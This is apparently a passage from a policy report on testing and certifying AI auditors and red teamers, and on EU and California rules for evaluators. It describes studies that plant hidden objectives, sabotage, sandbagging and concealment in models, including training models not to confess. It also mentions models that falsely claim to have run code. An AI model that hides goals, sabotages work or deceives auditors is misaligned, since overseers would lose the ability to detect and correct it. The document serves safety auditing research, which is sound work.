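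The problem is less obvious when two officers differ only in how readily they flag a bag. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats become rare, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. They want more evidence before flagging a bag, though their eyesight and knowledge haven't changed. A supervisor who saw only the misses might send such an officer on a course about bomb parts, when the officer mainly needed to flag more of the doubtful bags.

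Psychologists separate skill from willingness to flag with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose officer A finds 80% of threats and flags 5% of harmless bags, while officer B finds 90% and flags 20%. A's *d′* is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and B's is 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. B finds more threats, but A is better at telling threats from harmless bags.

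The same calculation gives a *d′* of about 1.4 for the hospital readings in the study by Evans and colleagues and about 1.8 for the laboratory readings. The estimate is rough because it pools different readers, but it suggests that the radiologists in normal work were more reluctant to flag a case and may also have searched less well.

An airport can't choose between officers A and B on *d′* alone. In 10,000 bags with ten threats, A would find about eight threats and stop about 500 harmless bags, while B would find about nine and stop about 2,000. The airport's managers or regulator should decide whether finding one more threat is worth 1,500 more searches. They can then set a maximum false alarm rate alongside the minimum detection rate. The earlier arithmetic also applies to this limit, so an officer who clears 14 out of 14 harmless bags has shown, with 95% confidence, a false alarm rate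 of no more than 20%.

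## Testing AI auditors and red teamers with planted flaws

An AI laboratory can train a flaw into a model, then give the model to a tester who doesn't know what the flaw is, much as an airport inserts a false pistol into an X-ray image to test its screeners. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people, and call the blind exercise an auditing game. The auditor looks for unwanted behaviour that a model hides or shows only in certain situations, so the work overlaps with red teaming. Researchers have mostly used these games to compare tools and methods, but a laboratory could also use them to test its staff.

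### How to plant a flaw

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe how they made 56 flawed models with 14 different behaviours. One behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour in four steps:

1. They took an ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it further. Some versions learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.
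2. They attacked the new model with prompts designed to make it confess, because many of the models readily admitted their flaw.
3. They trained it not to confess, using one of two methods.
4. They tried it on 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour and compared the result with the original model.

A qualification test also needs clean models, so that the examiner can count false alarms.

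### What human testers found

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the automated grader that scores its answers during training. A model with this objective gives whatever answer it expects to score highest, even if another would serve the user better. They also trained the model to conceal the objective. Four human teams then tried to find it in an auditing game. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

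The result doesn't show which teams were more skilled, because they did not all have the same access. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, report that teams with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, did much better than a team without access to the data. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, the models' answers alone were not enough to identify which models underperformed on purpose. A fair test of individuals has to give everyone the same access.

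A smaller game at Anthropic came closer to testing one person. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two clean models. An automated auditing agent questioned the models using about 700 starting instructions, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

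Bowman classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% sure about each of the three saboteurs and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each of the two clean models. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But three planted flaws are far too few to measure a detection rate. By the arithmetic used for X-ray screeners, finding all three shows with 95% confidence only that a person detects at least 37% of such flaws. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, and Bowman helped write up the game.

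Working alone, the agent identified one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but it lost these examples when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall summary. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A laboratory can teach and test the skill of choosing which transcripts to read.

### Skill, tools and instructions

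Sheshadri and colleagues also built an AI agent to investigate their flawed models and ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses after each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access.

Three additional ways of prompting the models made almost no difference. But when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for the same three techniques, the success rate rose to between 52% and 58%. The agent often did not use the techniques it had, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, in which the model continues a raw piece of text, the agent never tried it.

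Some tools made the agent perform worse. One altered the model's internal state to make it more honest, but altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other runs, the agent misinterpreted good evidence. For example, it read summaries of a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation and concluded that the model was flattering the user.

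The study tested only an agent, but people may make the same mistakes. An employer should therefore watch a tester use the tools, since a course certificate could show only that the tester knows the tools exist.

A tester's results can also depend on the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and finds that their instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, how precisely they described the risk, and what testers were allowed to do. In simulations with AI red teamers, changing the instructions strongly affected which attacks they tried and which harms they found. A tester may miss a danger because the instructions were poor, so an examiner needs to give every candidate the same instructions.

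These studies show that tools, access and instructions can change the results a great deal. None of them compares experienced red teamers with beginners, so they don't show how much a tester's experience matters.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A tester who finds planted flaws could still be poor at finding natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour may make it easier to audit than a model whose behaviour emerged gradually.

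Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this concern by using seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks in models, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability tools could find the quirk still varied greatly with the method. Their most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. The study used small models and automated investigators, so the differences may not be the same for human testers working on large models. But an examiner can't assume that two flaws are equally hard to find just because the models show them equally often.

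Planting a flaw can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with planted decision rules. The models' general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was much easier to tell apart from the original's. A candidate could notice that such a model repeated itself and guess that it was flawed without finding the flaw. Damage can also make a flaw harder to find. In these experiments, one of the interpretability tools worked better on models that had kept their general abilities.

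Wang and colleagues reduce the damage by blending the flawed model with the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) × *W*₀ + *q* × *W*ₜ

*W*₀ is the original model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and *W*ₜ is the weights after the flaw is planted. Setting *q* to 1 keeps the full flaw, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. An examiner can look for a value in between at which the model still shows the flaw reliably but otherwise behaves normally. The clean models should also get extra training on harmless material, so that signs of retraining don't reveal which models have the flaw.

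Natural flaws would be more realistic, and a few are well enough documented to use. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied two: Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after several rounds of conversation, and Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. They retrained a small share of each model's weights on blatant examples of the behaviour, on the theory that a model would learn it sooner if it already had a hidden tendency towards it. With 5% of its adjustable weights retrained, Qwen3.6 made false claims at 64% of the level reached by retraining all of them. It showed no sign of learning to have angry outbursts or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours that earlier searches had not found in it.

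This method could help an examiner check that a supposedly clean model has no hidden tendency towards a particular flaw. The examiner also has to confirm that someone can find the flaw in each flawed model with the tools allowed. Kane and colleagues screened seven of the smaller AuditBench models for how clearly they showed their stated flaw before using them. In a separate experiment, ten standard attacks brought out the hidden behaviour no more often in five flawed models than in five clean ones, so a candidate who had only those attacks would be guessing.

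Even with these checks, an employer learns more from a failed test than from a pass. Someone who keeps missing fairly easy planted flaws is unlikely to do better on subtler natural ones, but finding them all shows only that the person can find flaws of that kind.

### Leaks, teams and AI assistants

Any candidate can study the models and training data that Sheshadri and colleagues published. These models are good for practice, but an examination needs private ones, and even those could leak. Sheshadri and colleagues also released the software that generates the models, which a laboratory could use to plant new flaws for each round. The laboratory should vary the kinds of flaw as well, since candidates will talk to one another.

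Candidates for an individual qualification should work alone, with the same tools, because a team's success doesn't show what each member can do. A laboratory that normally sends out teams can test them too, but it should record the result as the team's and test again when an important member leaves.

AI agents will probably do more and more of the searching for flaws. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents three agents that audit models on their own, one of which plays the game that Marks and colleagues designed for people. If agents outperform human testers, an exam that tests how well people search unaided will lose much of its value. People would still have to instruct the agents, interpret the results and sign the report, and Bowman's game suggests that how they do these jobs can determine whether a saboteur gets through.

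The candidate should therefore have a standard agent during the test. The examiner should run that agent alone on every model beforehand and leave out most of the flaws it usually finds. Otherwise, a weak candidate could pass by copying the agent's report. When the laboratory changes to a much better agent, it will need harder models and should retest its staff.

### What a clean report can establish

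Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test finds harm in a dangerous model and *q*₀ the chance that it reports harm in an acceptable one. After *n* independent clean results, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

In Kaur's example of a good procedure, *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, so one clean result divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If *q*₀ were 85%, the same result would cut those odds by only a third, even though the test would catch just as many dangerous models. If a red team reports only how often its attacks succeed, readers therefore can't tell how much a clean result should lower the odds.

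Kaur argues that laboratories can estimate *q*₁, the chance that a procedure detects a dangerous capability, only by trying the procedure on a model known to have that capability, and finds that almost none report the result. An examination that uses both flawed and clean models can estimate how often a particular tester finds a real flaw and how often they report one that isn't there. The estimated detection rate will be too high if real models notice that they are being tested and behave better, which models with planted flaws may not do.

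*n* is easy to overstate. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting from scratch, preferably with a different tester. Fixed lists of prompts can also inflate *n*, because many of the prompts are variations on one another. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, count as only about 274 independent ones.

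Rare dangers are the hardest to rule out with a fixed list of prompts. With 520 independent prompts, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 has a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers during the test. That chance rises to 59% if the rate is one in 1,000, and to 95% if it is one in 10,000. Adding more prompts lowers the chance only slowly. Testers learn much more from each trial if their procedure is better at separating dangerous models from acceptable ones, which is a good argument for investing in skilled testers. However, Kaur's figures for such procedures are illustrations, not measurements of real red teams.

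Seth and Sankarapu argue that a red team can prove a model has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, but no red team can prove that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective throughout the test produces the same record as one that has none. In Kaur's terms, *q*₁ then equals *q*₀, and a clean report doesn't change the odds that the model has a hidden objective.

They want laboratories to supplement red teaming with evidence from inside the model, but they accept that the methods for getting it are not yet mature enough to be conclusive. The AuditBench results support that caution, because the interpretability tools did worse than the best prompting tools.

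Their argument is strongest for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Auditors have caught models that hid theirs imperfectly, so a clean report from a good auditor is still some evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. But no auditor should report that the model has none. An examiner can fail a candidate who makes that claim, even if it is true.

### A sample qualification test

The test below is for people who audit models by themselves and whose reports of finding no flaws will be acted on by a laboratory. No organisation has adopted it, and the numbers are suggestions.

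| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Models | 12 flawed and 12 clean, in random order. The candidate doesn't know how many of each there are |
| Flaws | Four habits that appear in ordinary use, four that need a particular trigger, and four hidden skills that a plain request won't reveal |
| Time | Two hours per model, three models a day for eight days |
| Tools | The same written instructions, access and auditing agent for every candidate |
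| Answer | One verdict per model, with a description of any flaw and the steps to reproduce it |
| Pass mark | At least 10 of the 12 flaws found, and no more than two clean models reported as flawed |

The hidden skills test how well candidates can elicit a model's abilities. These skills can be harmless, such as solving puzzles in an invented programming language, so nobody has to build a dangerous model for the exam. Bowman needed less than half an hour per model, but his saboteurs were overt. The two-hour time limit is a guess, and the laboratory should check it by having experienced auditors try the test. The trial would also show whether the pass mark suits the difficulty of the flaws, which a panel can estimate using the Angoff method.

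If a candidate correctly calls a model flawed but describes the wrong flaw, the examiners count a miss. If the candidate reports a problem in a clean model, meaning one with no planted flaw, the examiners try to reproduce it, because ordinary models have faults of their own. The clean models in Bowman's game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. If the problem is real, the examiners replace the model and don't count a false alarm.

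The next table gives the chance of passing, assuming that all the flaws are equally hard to find and that the results are independent.

| Flaws the candidate finds | Clean models the candidate flags | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 95% | 5% | 96% |
| 90% | 50% | 2% |

The test is good at keeping out weak auditors, but it also fails half of those who find 80% of flaws. They should be able to retake it with new models after more practice. A laboratory short of auditors could lower the pass mark from ten flaws to nine, but a candidate who typically finds only half of the flaws would then pass that part of the test about 7% of the time instead of 2%.

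If Ines just passes, with ten flaws found and two false alarms, the best estimate is that she finds 83% of flaws like these and wrongly flags 17% of clean models. By Kaur's formula, a clean report from her would divide the odds of a flaw by five. But with only 12 models of each kind, her true detection rate could be as low as 56% and her false alarm rate as high as 44%, each at 95% confidence. At those rates, a clean report would cut the odds by only about a fifth. The laboratory should therefore record her full score and have a second auditor repeat her most important work.

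The score should also list the results for each kind of flaw. Ines could pass after missing two of the four hidden skills, which would be a poor result for someone whose main job is elicitation.

Half the models in the test are flawed, so Ines's score may overstate how well she does in ordinary work, just as the radiologists' laboratory results overstated theirs. To check this, the laboratory can add two planted models to her normal work each quarter. She consents to the practice in general but isn't told which models are planted. The person who plants them must be able to stop her report from reaching a release decision, and must reveal the answer soon afterwards so she can learn from anything she missed.

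## Legal requirements in the European Union and the United States

The main AI laws in the European Union and California require competent people for some kinds of work but give no method for judging competence. None of them requires a test with planted flaws, or any other examination of an evaluator. An inspector could check compliance with a few of their requirements, such as how long an auditor must keep records. From 2029, California will restrict who may sell AI audits.

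### AI literacy and human oversight

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers the widest group of people. In its original wording, which took effect in February 2025, companies that supply or use AI systems must take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning enough skill and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The level required depends on the person's background and on how the company uses the system. Article 4 doesn't specify how these levels should differ, even between a red teamer and a clerk who uses a chatbot, though the red teamer should know far more.

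The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission originally proposed relieving companies of the literacy duty and asking governments to encourage literacy instead. Companies can check the amended text to see which duty they now have. The difference is small for staff qualifications, because neither the Act's original wording nor the Commission's proposal includes an examination or a minimum number of hours.

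Articles 14 and 26(2) apply to high-risk systems in the Act's narrow sense, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. A supermarket chain could break this rule by appointing someone who doesn't understand the applicants' scores or has no power to overrule them.

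Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must each confirm it separately. Police and border authorities may be exempt where lawmakers consider the check disproportionate.

The requirement for two checkers is the only one in the three articles that an inspector could verify by counting, but it sets the number of people, not a limit on their mistakes. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and they err independently, both will confirm only 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%.

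The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed purposes, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 14 and 26(2) will have little effect on the red teaming of general-purpose models, which fall outside the high-risk category.

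### Evaluation teams under the Code of Practice

The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models relate much more closely to a red teamer's work. A developer can comply with them by following the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, and its enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

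Signatories must use "adequately qualified" outside evaluators as well as their own. They may skip the outside evaluation if a new model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

The Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds for evaluation teams, including a relevant doctorate and three years of work in a directly relevant field. These examples are a guide rather than minimum requirements, and equivalent experience also counts. Having such a background, like meeting the five-year rule for bank testers, is weak evidence of skill.

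The Code is more specific about what evaluators should receive. Depending on the risk, this can include access to the model's written reasoning, data on its internal workings and a version with few safeguards, as long as the access doesn't endanger the model's security. Evaluators also need documentation, computing power and engineering help.

The Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days of access before release. This is its clearest measurable standard for evaluations, but even a good team could need more time, and a weak team could use the time poorly.

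### Reporting deadlines

Incident responders have more specific numbers to follow. The table uses Kodama and Chen's summary of the Code and of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
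| Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents, such as a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls | 15 days |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will set a 72-hour limit.

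A laboratory therefore needs someone on duty who can classify an incident quickly. This can be difficult because, under SB 53, deceptive behaviour doesn't count as an incident during a test designed to provoke it, but could in an ordinary run. The responder has to know what the test was for. The Code also requires a root cause analysis, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

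Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. If a responder dismisses a real incident as a false alarm, the period doesn't start, so a laboratory with weak responders could meet every deadline while leaving incidents unreported.

SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Including staff tiers in the framework would therefore make them legally enforceable. Outsiders could then rely on the tiers more, but the threat of a fine also gives the developer a reason to keep them vague or leave them out.

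### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside reviewers of AI companies. California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' articles. From 1 January 2029, one of the laws, AB 1405, prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without being registered. The details below come from the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

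A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a laboratory followed its SB 53 framework would probably count, but a test that only measures how well a model can hack may not. The law does not cover in-house testers, because it defines an auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier version of the companion law, SB 813, that also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which would have fitted capability tests better.

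To register, an auditor submits:

- its business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about how accurate, reliable or valid its methods are.

The auditor may remove trade secrets from the procedure. It must report any important change to its published information within 90 days. The state will publish the register with a statement that registration isn't an endorsement.

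The requirement to justify claims about accuracy is useful, but it applies only to auditors who make such claims, so an auditor who makes no claim about their miss rate doesn't have to measure it.

#### Independence and records

A registered auditor may not audit a company if the auditor has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest. The auditor also may not evaluate its own work, or assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject for the company during the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.

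Each report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. The auditor signs and dates a statement that it followed the law. It must keep the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years. As with CHECK reports, readers will be able to see which areas the auditor examined, but not what it missed in them.

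The long retention period could help with silent failures. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw in 2035, investigators could go back to a 2029 audit and work out whether the auditor misread the evidence or never looked at it. But the law doesn't require anyone to re-examine old audits, so somebody would have to notice a problem first.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and competence. Those standards require professional competence, but an accounting licence is not evidence of skill in testing AI.

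### The voluntary tier

SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor called the Independent Verification Organization (IVO), which the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Becoming an IVO is voluntary, as is hiring one.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to describe their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and how they meet the state's criteria, and to submit documents that allow the state to verify all this. The state's Government Operations Agency will write the criteria. It must consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses.

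An IVO may charge the company market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO must report every year on its methods, funding and governance. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, and these must take account of poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that raises doubts about the IVO's competence.

The designation was more valuable to developers in earlier drafts. Under one version, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but doesn't settle it. This seems wise, since strong legal protection would have given developers a reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

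Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom brought forward some of their deadlines in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and application procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Register of auditors opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

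Auditors will therefore have about 13 months to register before the ban begins.

### Neither law tests an auditor's skill

Neither statute requires an individual to pass or retake an examination, or to have a minimum number of years of experience. AB 1405 requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, and makes the auditor responsible for ensuring that they do. SB 813 has the state consider whether an organisation's expertise is "sufficient", but does not define the term.

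Under AB 1405, an auditor can be a single person, and from 2029 that person will need to register with the state to do covered audits. This requirement comes close to a licence, but the state does not check that the person can do the work well before registering them.

A team standard suits AI audits, but it makes a weak member easier to miss. Suppose an audit team has one excellent microbiologist and three people who know no biology. The team as a whole has the expertise, but if the microbiologist is ill for half the audit, the others may sign off on answers they can't judge. CHECK deals with this by making a named leader, qualified in the right discipline, responsible for the report.

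California could still add a test without a new law. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards, including for competence, and SB 813 requires it to decide what IVOs must show. The agency could, for example, ask each applicant to audit a set of models, some with planted flaws, using the staff it would send to a laboratory. The agency's working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, could help build the test, but the agency would have to keep the answers from companies that might later hire the applicants.

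### The objection about fragmented standards

One objection to state auditing laws is that a company selling one model everywhere could face different rules in each state. Legislators in 47 states have introduced more than 600 AI bills, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Some AI executives had tried to avoid state regulation. Auditors could have to fill in many forms about the same staff, and small ones might stop working in some states.

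SB 813 partly addresses fragmentation by requiring the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing professional standards and to accept audits that companies have commissioned to meet substantially similar requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two California bills, which suggests that they didn't regard fragmentation as a decisive problem.

The bills' supporters have mostly argued that outside auditors are needed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be expected to grade its own homework. That is a good reason to have outside auditors, but not to have different rules for them in each state. Newsom called for national regulation when he signed the bills, and a national standard would solve the problem of differing state rules.

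For now, states could at least share evidence of people's qualifications. A common test for AI auditors could be valid across state lines, as FEMA's qualifications are, even if the states' audit laws differed.

### Illinois, Massachusetts and the White House

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires companies to put their own safety frameworks into practice and a third party to report every year on whether they comply. These reports are useful, but a developer could comply fully with a poor framework. The third party also needs different skills from a red team's, since an auditor can compare records with promises well without being able to draw out a model's full abilities.

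A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of AI models every four months. These evaluations would need far more people with red-teaming skills. Anthropic has backed the bill, while OpenAI has supported a narrower version.

At the federal level, the United States has only a voluntary accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump at the White House in September. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A company could fulfil this pledge by hiring a weak evaluator and would face no legal penalty under the accord.

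### Who does the assessing now

In November, OpenAI named the first four outside organizations that will work with its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
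| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Outside testers usually get much less access.

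Transluce's task is the most relevant to missed dangers because it examines the tests as well as the model. If Transluce planted known flaws in a few models, it could measure how often OpenAI's tests find them.

Anthropic announced in mid-September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. Once AB 1405 takes full effect, a registered auditor in this position would have to consider whether the relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

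Non-profit evaluators can depend on the laboratories too. METR says that it generally takes no payment from AI companies, but that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). SB 813's ban on payment that depends on the result wouldn't remove this incentive, because a laboratory can decline to invite an evaluator back.

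Evaluators also get little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before release but received four, a fifth of the time the Code of Practice recommends. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

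### What auditors propose for themselves

SecureBio's figures are public because it reports under AEF-1, a voluntary standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions, and evaluators who follow it report the circumstances of each evaluation and their conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio's disclosure shows that its team was rushed, which is a good reason to place less trust in a finding of no dangers. But a standard for working conditions can't show how many dangers the same team would have found with more time.

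In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. Auditors would get deep access to information that companies don't publish. Like biosafety levels, the levels describe the work rather than the people doing it, so a laboratory or regulator would still have to decide who is fit to carry out an audit at the highest level.

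California may go further. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations from state officials and outside experts. The recommendations include mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that auditors wouldn't have to please companies to get work.

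These are proposals, and legislators can't introduce bills on them until they return on 7 December. The licences would also go to organisations. To revoke a licence for poor expertise, the state would need a way to find out what the auditor had missed.

Strict rules could also reduce the supply of auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom has pushed for laws on IVOs, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths. A rule against any ties to a laboratory could therefore exclude many of the best testers.

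### From a laboratory to an auditor

Suppose Ines works for a large AI developer in San Francisco that has signed the Code of Practice. The Code requires the developer to put together a qualified evaluation team, and her experience helps it meet that requirement. She doesn't need to register with California because she tests her own employer's models. Since her job includes assessing catastrophic risks, SB 53 protects her from retaliation if she reports a serious danger to the authorities. Her employer must also let her report such a danger anonymously inside the company.

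On 1 April 2029, Ines moves to a registered auditing firm. The firm's registration seems to cover her, so she takes no state examination. The firm could send her to audit a rival laboratory that same day, as long as the team as a whole has the right skills.

Until April 2030, the firm can't assign her to audit anything she worked on in a significant way at her old laboratory. If she tested only hacking skills there, she might be able to join an audit of its biology controls sooner, although any shares she still owned in the company could rule her out.

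After April 2030, the firm could apparently send Ines to evaluate a test procedure she had designed. The ban on auditing one's own work applies to the registered auditor, which is the firm, and the firm didn't design the procedure. If Ines had registered on her own, she would be the auditor and the ban would have no end date. A careful firm would still not assign her to evaluate her own work.

Ines may not discuss a job with a laboratory while she is auditing it, but she may start work there as soon as the audit is over. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made her wait 12 months. Dropping that rule makes it easier to recruit auditors in a small field, but it gives Ines a reason to be lenient with a laboratory she would like to work for.

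Nobody is required to ask how an auditor did on a test with planted flaws. An auditor who found five of 12 flaws could be assigned to the same audits as one who found ten. But if a firm claims in its registration that its methods find most hidden flaws, it has to explain the basis for that claim, and high scores on such tests would be good evidence.

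## What the cases share, and a worked set of tiers for AI staff

The table compares eight of the older qualification schemes. A dash means the scheme leaves the point to employers or other laws.

| Who or what qualifies | Entry test | Supervised practice | Expiry | Vetting | How misses come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor operator, for one plant | Written examination and operating test | Five control manipulations, at the plant or on a simulator | Six years, with an operating test every year | Medical examination | Planted faults on a simulator; instruments at the plant |
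| An American laboratory worker, for listed pathogens | – | – | Three years for government approval, one year for training | Federal security check, and more for the worst agents | Growth tests on samples; yearly review of the method |
| A team leader in CHECK, Britain's scheme for testing government systems | Technical examination and professional title | – | Three years | Government clearance | Reviews of reports |
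| An outside team that attacks an EU bank | – | Five years' experience for the manager, two for each of two others | The bank checks again for each test | Five references | Replay of the attack with the bank's defenders |
| A wildfire commander, up to Type 3 | Task book | The task book itself | Five years without doing the job | – | Mostly the fire |
| An American mammogram reader | Board certificate or three months' training | 240 examinations | 960 readings every two years | State medical licence | Cancers that appear years later |
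| An American reader of cervical smears | Ten slides with known answers | – | One year | – | The yearly slides |
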